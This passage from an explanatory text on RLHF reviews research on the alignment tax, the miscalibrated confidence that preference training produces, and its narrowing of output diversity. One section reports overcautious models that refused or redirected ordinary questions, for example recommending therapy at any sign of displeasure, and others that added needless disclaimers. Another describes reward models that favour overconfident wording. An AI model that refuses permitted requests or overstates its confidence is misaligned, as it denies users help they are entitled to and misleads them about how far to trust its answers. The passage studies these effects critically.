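A cheap method can still fail Hubinger's remaining test, performance competitiveness, if its models perform worse than models trained in other ways. RLHF makes language models more useful to people who give them instructions, but it can also weaken skills they already had, a loss researchers call the alignment tax.

### What raters preferred in InstructGPT

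In the best-known evidence of a gain, from 2022, raters preferred an InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Ouyang and colleagues found that when the two models were the same size, raters chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt began with examples of following instructions. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for part of that lead. Raters preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to a model of the same size with supervised fine-tuning only.

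These win rates measure raters' preferences on prompts that OpenAI's customers typed into its web page for trying out models. About 57% of the prompts asked for brainstorming or other open-ended writing, and only about 18% asked for classification or answers to questions. Raters who had labeled none of the training data favored InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of the people who labeled its training data.

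Some of the gain was in accuracy. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, raters found invented details in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, an automatic grader judged 25% of the largest GPT-3 model's answers both true and informative, compared with 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 69% for InstructGPT.

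OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0. RLHF clearly outperformed the alternatives for OpenAI's customers. InstructGPT beat the supervised model in 73% of comparisons, while the FLAN model beat it in only 30% and the T0 model in 27%.

### Skills that got worse

The results were less favorable on standard language tests. The table gives Ouyang and colleagues' scores for 175-billion-parameter models, with solved examples included in each prompt. F1 measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the expected answer, and BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation.

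| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (accuracy) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about figures in a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC, a series of questions about a passage (F1) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
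| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Reading comprehension and translation scores fell most between the second and third columns, which suggests that policy optimization caused most of the decline. The comparison is inexact because the RLHF runs started from a slightly different supervised model, trained with fewer passes over the demonstrations and some pretraining text mixed in.

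The last column is the version that OpenAI called InstructGPT. During policy optimization, it also trained the model to predict ordinary pretraining text, adding this term to the objective:

γ · E[ log π(x) ], averaged over pretraining text x

The weight γ sets how much the old task counts. Including the old task recovered most of the losses and barely affected raters' preferences, but it doubled the time policy optimization took.

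A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient on the 1.3-billion-parameter model to 100 times its default, which lowers η from 50 to 0.5. Performance on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty measures drift only on the training prompts, which rarely resembled these tests, while pretraining text is far more varied.

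### Larger models and misleading averages

Bai and colleagues, who collected the HH-RLHF labels, found that RLHF's effect on task performance depended on model size. They compared Anthropic's models before and after RLHF on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and story completion. Small models got worse, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no solved examples and held steady when it did. RLHF on ordinary conversation also improved the programming of models that Anthropic had first fine-tuned on code. The labels may have suited large models better than small ones because they came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models.

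A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The average went from 73.7% to 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that the training had not substantially altered the model's capability. Thirteen scores rose and 15 fell, some by more than 10 points. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Many of these changes could be due to chance. The AMC 12 math contest, for example, has only 25 questions, so its rise from 20% to 32% amounts to three more correct answers.

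Even a stable score on one exam can conceal losses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. They count the questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards, then subtract the number expected from guessing. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options, the share of questions that go from right to wrong by luck is

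(1 − a_before) / (k − 1) · (1 − a_after)

Here a_before and a_after are the model's accuracy before and after training. If accuracy is 74% both times and each question has four options, luck alone would turn about 2.3% of answers from right to wrong and as many from wrong to right. Any right-to-wrong changes beyond that suggest that the model has forgotten something or no longer retrieves it as easily.

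With this method, Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting after instruction tuning in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, mostly on questions about culture and general knowledge. Math performance improved, and larger models forgot less. Their instruction-tuned models had gone through several kinds of training, so these results don't isolate the effect of RLHF.

### Right answers in the wrong form

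A model can score lower on a benchmark without getting worse at the skill it tests. One DROP passage gives a city's population by age, and a question asks which age group was the second largest. The expected answer is "25 to 44". Raters may well prefer a full sentence, such as "It was people aged 25 to 44", but a simple F1 score gives that sentence 60 instead of 100 because it adds four words to the three expected ones.

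Ouyang and colleagues' scores suggest that answer format matters a great deal on DROP. Without solved examples, InstructGPT scored 15.2 and GPT-3 scored 27.5. With examples that showed what kind of answer to give, the gap shrank from 12.3 points to 1.9. A few examples could hardly have taught InstructGPT to reason about numbers, so it must have kept most of that skill. But format cannot explain every loss, because the version without pretraining text trailed GPT-3 on SQuADv2 by 20.6 points without examples and still by 17.8 with them.

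Rigid formats can also make other measurements unreliable. Bai and colleagues tried to test for gender bias by having models complete sentences such as "The CEO was a". RLHF had made gendered completions more than ten times less likely, so the few that remained were too noisy to show how biased the models were. Base models often need carefully designed prompts to show what they know, so an improvement after instruction training may reflect easier access to knowledge the model already had.

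### Refusals and overcaution

RLHF can also make a model withhold help that it could give. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. They attributed this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

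The way they collected labels encouraged this. In conversations meant to provoke bad behavior, raters chose the more harmful of two answers, so the labels taught the reward model what to avoid but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. A flat refusal scored very well and was easy to learn. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem, and the researchers planned to have raters choose the best answer in future.

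Larger reward models handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness labels ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

InstructGPT showed a milder form of overcaution. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it produced a disclaimer that no one could predict the result accurately, followed by a list of possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because they had told raters to reward humility about what the model knew. Such faults matter to users, but an exam score would not reflect them.

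### Forgetting as the policy drifts

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, isolated the effect of RLHF by comparing each model with its instruction-tuned version. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF labels by repeatedly fine-tuning it on its own best-of-n answers. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

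Several remedies reduced the loss but also lowered the reward. Averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off:

θ_average = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

For example, if a parameter went from 0.30 to 0.50 during RLHF, α = 0.5 would set it to 0.40. This needs no further training, so a developer can easily try many values of α. Interpolating usually outperformed stopping RLHF early or penalizing changes to the parameters. It also beat mixing in pretraining data on two of three tests, even when that data outnumbered the RLHF data four to one.

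Lin and colleagues refined the method by using different values of α for different layers. This slightly improved the scores of Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2, and the win rate against GPT-4, with GPT-4 as the judge, from 8.1% to 9.3%. Harmon and colleagues later found that merging models did not reliably prevent forgetting in other training pipelines.

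### Why training on a model's own answers can preserve skills

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on new tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions and tool use, then tested its older skills on six unrelated benchmarks. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty and rewarded only correct results. Both methods could reach similar performance on the new task, but the model lost much more of its old ability with supervised fine-tuning.

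How much a model forgot depended on its drift from the starting policy π₀, as measured on the new task by

E[ KL( π₀ ‖ π ) ]

This measure, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the starting policy's answers, so it becomes large when training nearly eliminates answers the model used to give. The RLHF penalty reverses the order, KL(π ‖ π_ref), and averages over the trained policy's answers. KL(π_ref ‖ π) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, the size of the parameter changes explained only 34% to 58%.

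If a question has two correct answers, A and B, reinforcement learning makes both more likely, in proportion to how often the model already gives them. Supervised fine-tuning instead copies the demonstrations, which in this example always use B.

| | Answer A (correct) | Answer B (correct) | Wrong answers | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 85% | 14% | 1% | 0.78 |
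| After supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 98% | 1% | 3.2 |

Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but the second has stopped giving its usual answer for no benefit. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed that the demonstrations mattered more than the algorithm. In the image experiment, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimize drift caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

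*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning across several tasks and models. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that further reinforcement learning barely reduced the ability of distilled DeepSeek-R1 models to follow instructions.

This result may not apply directly to RLHF. InstructGPT's policy also learned from its own answers, but when its RLHF training included no pretraining text, it did worse than the supervised model on four of the five tests in the table of benchmark scores. One likely reason is that a learned reward model can keep scoring one acceptable answer above another, so the policy keeps drifting, whereas a reward for correctness stops changing the policy once every answer is correct.

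Developers who use DPO may lose the protection against forgetting altogether. On the science task, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a model with SimPO, a relative of DPO, on answers the model had not written. This caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

### The preference stage in open models

Open models allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare versions before and after each training stage. *CapTrack* (2026) measured forgetting in models trained further on legal and medical material. Instruction fine-tuning caused the most forgetting in every group of capabilities, so it was the main source of the tax in these experiments. DPO, a form of preference training, caused much less, and when it followed instruction fine-tuning it recovered some of what the model had lost.

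*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports less favorable results for reward models built from successive versions of Tülu 3. Supervised fine-tuning made the model a better starting point, but the later training stages lowered scores in every category and reversed most of the gain in reasoning. These scores measure how well each version can learn to judge answers, which may differ from how well it writes them.

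Preference training improved Olmo 3's reasoning model, but its labels recorded only which of two responses came from the larger model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that the Olmo 3 chat model also used pairs judged by GPT, and that the last training stage of both models used automatically checked rewards. None of these comparisons isolates policy optimization on a reward learned from human raters. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) does study the alignment tax with human labels. It compares ways of choosing training pairs from HH-RLHF by how much reward they gain and how much the model forgets.

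### How good the finished product is

Commercial models provide even less evidence of RLHF's own effect. If RLHF lowered a coding score by three points and later training on checkable programs raised it by 15, customers would see only the net gain of 12 unless the developer published the intermediate scores. Because later training also affects performance, it is wrong to credit RLHF with the skills of a strong 2026 model.

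RLHF is performance-competitive if including it doesn't leave a developer with a worse product than leaving it out. A loss that later training repairs does little harm, because customers use the finished product. The evidence suggests that RLHF meets this standard for general assistants. Raters strongly preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model, large models lost little performance on average, and mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the benchmark losses.

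The case for RLHF is weaker for expert work and long agentic tasks. Most of the direct evidence comes from models released by 2023, and the clearest gains are in rater preference. When raters cannot check the work, a high win rate may reflect persuasive answers, so developers need tests of whether the work is correct. Where such tests exist, they can also serve as the reward, and training on them may improve the work more directly than RLHF does.

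## How RLHF affects calibration

Benchmark scores show how often a model is right, but users also need to know which of its answers to trust. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

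ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) · | accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin |

Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 42 right (70%), then answers 40 with 60% confidence and gets 22 right (55%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

Confidence can be uninformative even when ECE is low. This model is right 64% of the time, so it could have an ECE of zero by reporting 64% confidence on every question, but that would not help anyone decide which answers to check. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) therefore also measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

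Researchers can measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities, such as the probability it gives to the letter B on a multiple-choice question, or ask the model to state its confidence in words. The two measures can differ, as when a model writes that it is 60% sure of an answer it would give 99% of the time.

### Why optimization sharpens probabilities

Pretraining favors calibrated probabilities because its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual text. If A is the right answer to 70% of a set of similar questions, the average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives A a probability of 70%. Giving A 95% would raise the loss to 0.93.

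Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this reasoning from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. They prove that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no systematic adjustment, such as lowering 70% to 60% wherever it occurs, would reduce the loss. They assume that pretraining finds any adjustment that is easy to learn. Under this assumption, calibration should hold only if the model can predict what it will answer before it starts writing.

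Policy optimization has a different objective, which can make a calibrated model overconfident. For example, a reference policy might give answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, with A scoring 1 higher. At η = 2, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to about 95%. If A is still right on only 70% of such questions, the model is overconfident by 25 percentage points, because its probability for A rose without any new evidence.

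If we view the ideal policy as a Bayesian update, the score serves as strong evidence, which is sometimes justified. Suppose the reward model always scored the right answer 1 higher. On the questions where B was right, A's probability would fall from 70% to 24%. The policy would then favor the right answer every time, with 95% confidence when it was A and 76% when it was B, so it would be underconfident. The policy becomes overconfident when the optimization is stronger than the information in the reward justifies.

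Sharper probabilities can improve the answers. If A is correct for 70% of a set of questions that a policy cannot tell apart, the policy is right 70% of the time when it always answers A, but only 58% of the time when it answers A on a random 70% of them. Always choosing A is sensible, but the probability the policy assigns to A then no longer indicates how doubtful the answer is.

### Why stated confidence rises

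A reward model can also favor confident wording directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) had four published models answer commonsense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The two with only supervised fine-tuning gave a wide range of ratings, while their counterparts trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ones.

To find the cause, Leng and colleagues made two copies of each answer and added a confidence rating of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward model ArmoRM and a DPO model, whose probabilities imply a reward, consistently gave the more confident copy a higher reward, even when the answer was bad. Comparison datasets seldom contain explicit confidence ratings, so this bias probably generalizes from something else in the labels, perhaps raters' preference for an assertive tone.

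A model's answer can sound certain even when it contains no statement of confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compares how often people relied on different phrasings with the scores OpenAssistant's reward model gave those phrasings.

| Phrasing | Share of cases in which people relied on it | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 86% | 4.03 |
| With words expressing certainty | 89% | 0.82 |
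| With words expressing doubt | 10% | −1.86 |

This reward model favored plain statements over both hedged and emphatic ones. People relied on plain statements nearly as often as on emphatic ones, so a policy that learned only to drop its hedges would have about the same effect on their reliance as one that learned to be emphatic.

### Measurements before and after training

The best-known measurement comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the model's ECE was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after post-training. OpenAI included all four options for each question in the calculation, so these figures are not comparable with measurements of only the chosen answer. The reward during training came partly from human preferences and partly from GPT-4 classifiers that applied written rules.

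*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) interprets GPT-4's loss of calibration as a tradeoff for fewer invented facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that pretraining leads to calibration and therefore to errors, so a model that never erred would have to be miscalibrated. On this view, some loss of calibration is desirable, but the argument applies to the probabilities of freely written answers. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where overconfidence has no such benefit.

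Newer open models show larger losses of calibration. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared base models with their released, instruction-tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows four of the seven pairs.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, released | ECE, base | ECE, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
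| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so inflated confidence explains nearly all of the increase in calibration error. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%. These comparisons cover all of post-training, so they cannot show how much of the harm to calibration came from RLHF.

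Nakkiran and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of preference training. They sampled 50 answers from the model for each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, regardless of size, while released models were often overconfident. Among three models built on Mistral-7B, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that was also trained with DPO. This fits their theory, because supervised fine-tuning, unlike DPO, uses the same kind of loss as pretraining.

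*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can also significantly degrade calibration. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) tested reasoning models on trivia questions. A model trained only by reinforcement learning had an ECE of 0.156, which was 0.042 higher than its non-reasoning counterpart's. Two models with only supervised fine-tuning had ECEs of 0.183 and 0.127, which were 0.073 and 0.015 higher than their counterparts'. Models that had gone through both stages were better calibrated than their counterparts.

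These results don't necessarily contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, whose theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data. Reasoning can also disturb calibration in models that haven't been trained with a reward. When base models worked through math problems step by step, their most common answer was almost always right, but many attempts ended in other answers, so the models were underconfident.

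Models also differ in which training stages make them more confident. Yao and colleagues found that the gap between OLMo 2's first and second choices grew at every stage, while Tülu 3's grew during supervised fine-tuning and DPO but not afterward. On MMLU, each released model's median probability for its own answer was between 0.89 and 1.0, well above its accuracy.

### What the remedies restore

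The oldest remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds between any two answers by a constant T. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that an RLHF policy trained with Bai and colleagues' method at first looked very miscalibrated, but that setting T to 2.5 largely corrected this on several tasks, using the same value for each. The researchers cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that temperature scaling could not fix.

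The worked example shows how that could happen. A temperature of about 3.4 brings answer A back from 95% to 70%. On a second question, where A again scored 1 higher but the reference policy gave it 50%, RLHF would raise A to 88%, and the same temperature would lower it only to 64%. A single temperature restores every probability only if training has multiplied all the log-odds by the same factor.

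*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by predicting a separate temperature for each token. On three benchmarks, the method improved calibration by 10% to 50% or more compared with earlier methods and kept RLHF's performance gains. However, temperature has little effect on how confident a model's wording sounds. The models tested in *Relying on the Unreliable* preferred expressions of certainty to expressions of doubt even at the maximum temperature.

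Asking a model to state its confidence can also help. *Just Ask for Calibration* found that GPT-4's and ChatGPT's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than their token probabilities, even after temperature scaling. This is compatible with Leng and colleagues' finding that preference training inflates stated confidence, since stated confidence can become less calibrated during training and still be better calibrated than token probabilities.

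Leng and colleagues tried to correct the inflation at its source. In one method, they fine-tuned the reward model to prefer high confidence ratings on answers that had won their comparisons and low ratings on answers that had lost. In the other, they left the reward model alone and changed the reward for answers that came with a rating:

reward = r + 2 · (r − r_avg) · (s − 0.5)

Here r is the answer's score without the rating, r_avg is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 above average gains 0.8 if the stated confidence is 90% and loses 0.8 if it is 10%. For an answer that scores 1 below average, the signs reverse.

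Across six datasets and two model families, both methods gave lower calibration error than ordinary PPO, with similar or better accuracy. On grade-school math problems, the retrained reward model cut a Llama model's ECE by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. Asking for ratings during PPO while keeping the ordinary reward model worked less well, which supports the claim that the reward model was part of the problem.

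Neither method needs answers marked as right or wrong. This saves labelling work, but it also means that both methods reward confidence in a persuasive error if it scores above average. The formula also gives a policy no reason to report a moderate confidence such as 70%. The adjustment is linear in s, so the policy gains most by claiming 100% when it expects an above-average score and 0% when it expects a below-average one.

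A developer who can check the answers can avoid both problems by setting the penalty to the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). For a model that is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 if its stated confidence is 70% and 0.27 if it is 95%, so accurate reporting minimizes the penalty.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines three methods that reward accurate confidence and finds that the trained models' confidence ratings still cluster at a few high values. Supervised fine-tuning for calibration before this training spread the ratings out. For one method, DCPO, it raised the rank correlation between average confidence and accuracy from 0.619 to 0.976 across math datasets, but only from 0.548 to 0.643 on general reasoning. These correlations show whether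 a model is less confident on harder datasets, not whether its stated percentages are right.

Supervised fine-tuning can also improve calibration after reinforcement learning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took a Qwen model that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained it in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration. Further reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy mainly by making the model more accurate.

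Hu and colleagues instead interpolated between the parameters of the base and released models, much as Lin and colleagues had done to recover lost skills. For Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, a mixture with 70% of the weight on the released model had an ECE of 0.065, against 0.320 for the released model alone. Its accuracy was 33.0%, higher than that of either original model. However, mixing in the base model weakens instruction following and can dilute safety training. Toxicity increased as the base model's share grew.

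### Whether the loss is inherent in RLHF

The RLHF objective itself causes some distortion in token probabilities. Whenever one answer consistently scores higher than another, the ideal policy moves away from the reference policy's probabilities, and a larger η moves it further. Careful raters cannot prevent this, because the objective contains no term for matching confidence to accuracy. But developers can often correct much of the distortion after training.

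Stated confidence depends much more on what developers choose to reward. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward humility, and the model hedged too much. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, RLHF without a length penalty did not change stated confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes current practice partly to benchmarks that score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero, which makes guessing always the better strategy.

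Human comparisons are poorly suited to correcting miscalibration. A rater sees one pair of answers at a time, but it takes many answers to tell whether 70% was the right level of confidence. The rater also has to know which answers are right, so calibration is hardest to label on expert questions, where reliable confidence would help users most.

Overstated confidence counts against RLHF mainly on outer alignment, because a policy that fully pursued a reward favoring it would mislead people about how much to trust the policy. It also lowers performance competitiveness wherever a business uses a model's confidence to decide which cases a person should review, though the less expensive fixes keep this loss small when token probabilities are enough for that decision.

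## How RLHF narrows the range of outputs

A model that puts too much probability on one answer repeats that answer too often. A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may give the same one every time: "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged." Researchers call this mode collapse, because the mode of a distribution is its most likely value.

### How researchers measure variety

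*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of diversity. Per-input diversity is how much a model's answers to one prompt differ. Across-input diversity is how much its answers vary across many prompts, with one answer taken per prompt, and it shows whether the model uses the same style whatever the question. *Artificial Hivemind* (Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also compares different models' answers to the same prompt.

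All three need a score for how much the texts in a set differ from each other. Lexical scores count distinct word sequences. Semantic scores turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and subtract the average similarity between vectors from 1. Logical scores use a classifier to check how often sentences from two answers contradict or imply each other. These scores can move in opposite directions. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, an Olmo 3 reasoning model's stories became more varied in wording but more similar in meaning after training, with the lexical score rising from 0.23 to 0.80 and the semantic score falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

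If researchers can sort answers into distinct ideas, they can also calculate an effective number of ideas from each idea's share p:

effective number = exp( −Σ p · log p )

Four equally common ideas count as 4, and four ideas with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% count as 3.6.

### Why the objective and the raters favor the usual answer

Average reward is highest when a policy always gives the top-scoring answer, even if its lead is small. Only the KL penalty keeps the other answers in use. Suppose a reference policy tells four jokes equally often, and they score 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Under the ideal policy π*, the top joke's share is 29% at η = 1, 64% at η = 10 and 99% at η = 50. These shares are the same even if the small differences in score are only errors in the reward model.

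When answers score exactly the same, π* keeps them in the reference policy's proportions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters break such ties in favor of familiar text, because people tend to like what they have met before and what is easy to process. They call this typicality bias and add it to the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for π* gives

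π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α·η) · exp( η · r_true(x, y) )

Any positive α therefore raises the reference distribution to a power above one. The table gives an illustrative example with four equally good answers and a power of 3, which is the value when α = 0.5 and η = 4.

| | A | B | C | D | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.6 |
| Ideal policy | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 2.4 |

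To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer that had equal ratings for correctness. Raters tended to find the answer to which a base model assigned higher probability more helpful, with α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. Some of this effect could reflect real quality, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more probable.

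The size of the effect on a policy is also uncertain, and the evidence supports the direction of the bias better than the exponent of 3 in the example. The estimates use log-likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average per token, the exponent for a 100-token answer would be 1 + α·η/100, or about 1.06 at η = 10. Even this small increase above 1 could matter, because the total log-likelihoods of long answers can differ by dozens of nats.

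Both mechanisms are part of the objective, so the better a policy optimizes it, the narrower the policy's outputs become. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce typicality bias or other biases that raters share.

### Experiments on RLHF and released models

Kirk and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about RLHF itself, though it dates from 2023. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models to summarize Reddit posts, using PPO and a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. GPT-4 judged the RLHF summaries better than those from supervised fine-tuning, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were not in the training data. In a separate instruction-following test, RLHF models performed much better than supervised ones on multi-step instructions unlike those in training.

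Kirk and colleagues then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than the supervised model's. Across posts, the RLHF model's summaries were only slightly less varied. The logical score did not differ meaningfully in either case. Using the same reward model to pick the best of 16 supervised summaries did not reduce variety across posts, so the reward model alone cannot explain the RLHF model's small drop across posts. Initial tests on the instruction-following models found no clear loss of diversity, perhaps because the measures suit short texts better than long ones.

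Under the simple theory, a stronger KL penalty should have kept the policy closer to the more varied supervised model, but in one experiment it lowered both quality and per-input diversity. Training must therefore narrow outputs in some way that the formula for π* doesn't capture.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with Meta's instruction-tuned version and three versions from the Tülu 3 pipeline on tasks that reward unpredictability. Asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the base model slightly favored 7, while Meta's tuned version gave 7 most of the time. Tuning made the existing preference for 7 much stronger, as the exponent above would predict.

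The models also played games against an opponent that knew each model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. In hide-and-seek, a player who chose spots at random would win about 86% of the time. For rock-paper-scissors, the table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, which would be 0 for random play.

| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | Hide-and-seek, wins | Rock-paper-scissors, net score |
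|---|---|---|
| Base | 75.5% | −15.0 |
| Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning | 53.1% | −21.3 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | 34.9% | −34.0 |
| Tülu 3, all stages | 33.2% | −33.6 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 31.0% | −50.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model more predictable, and preference training made it even more predictable. None of these versions used PPO on a reward learned from raters, so the results are for related methods.

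In a smaller test, people compared four-line poems from the base model and two tuned models. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests but never the most pleasant. West and Potts found that people's overall preferences had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If preference labels for creative writing follow the same pattern, RLHF will reward pleasant poems and give original ones no advantage.

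### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* reports that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed just two clusters, one calling time a river and the other a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used the river and 13.6% the weaver, and there were many rarer images. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. The claim of just two clusters was mistaken, but answers that use the same image nine times out of ten still show little variety. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

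Their objection to the similarity scores is more damaging. *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs still scored above 0.8, the original study's threshold for convergence. The original study's same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some effect remains. Without human answers to the same prompts, it is unclear how much narrower the models are than people. Comparing finished models also can't show whether RLHF made them alike, since they may share pretraining text.

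### Which training stage removes variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through their training stages, sampling 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Diversity left |
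|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning model learned from the answers of only two other models, which probably explains why it lost so much diversity early, leaving little for DPO to remove. The chat model learned from a broader set of answers and lost more diversity to DPO. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that diversity fell at every stage in OLMo 2, an older model from the same developer.

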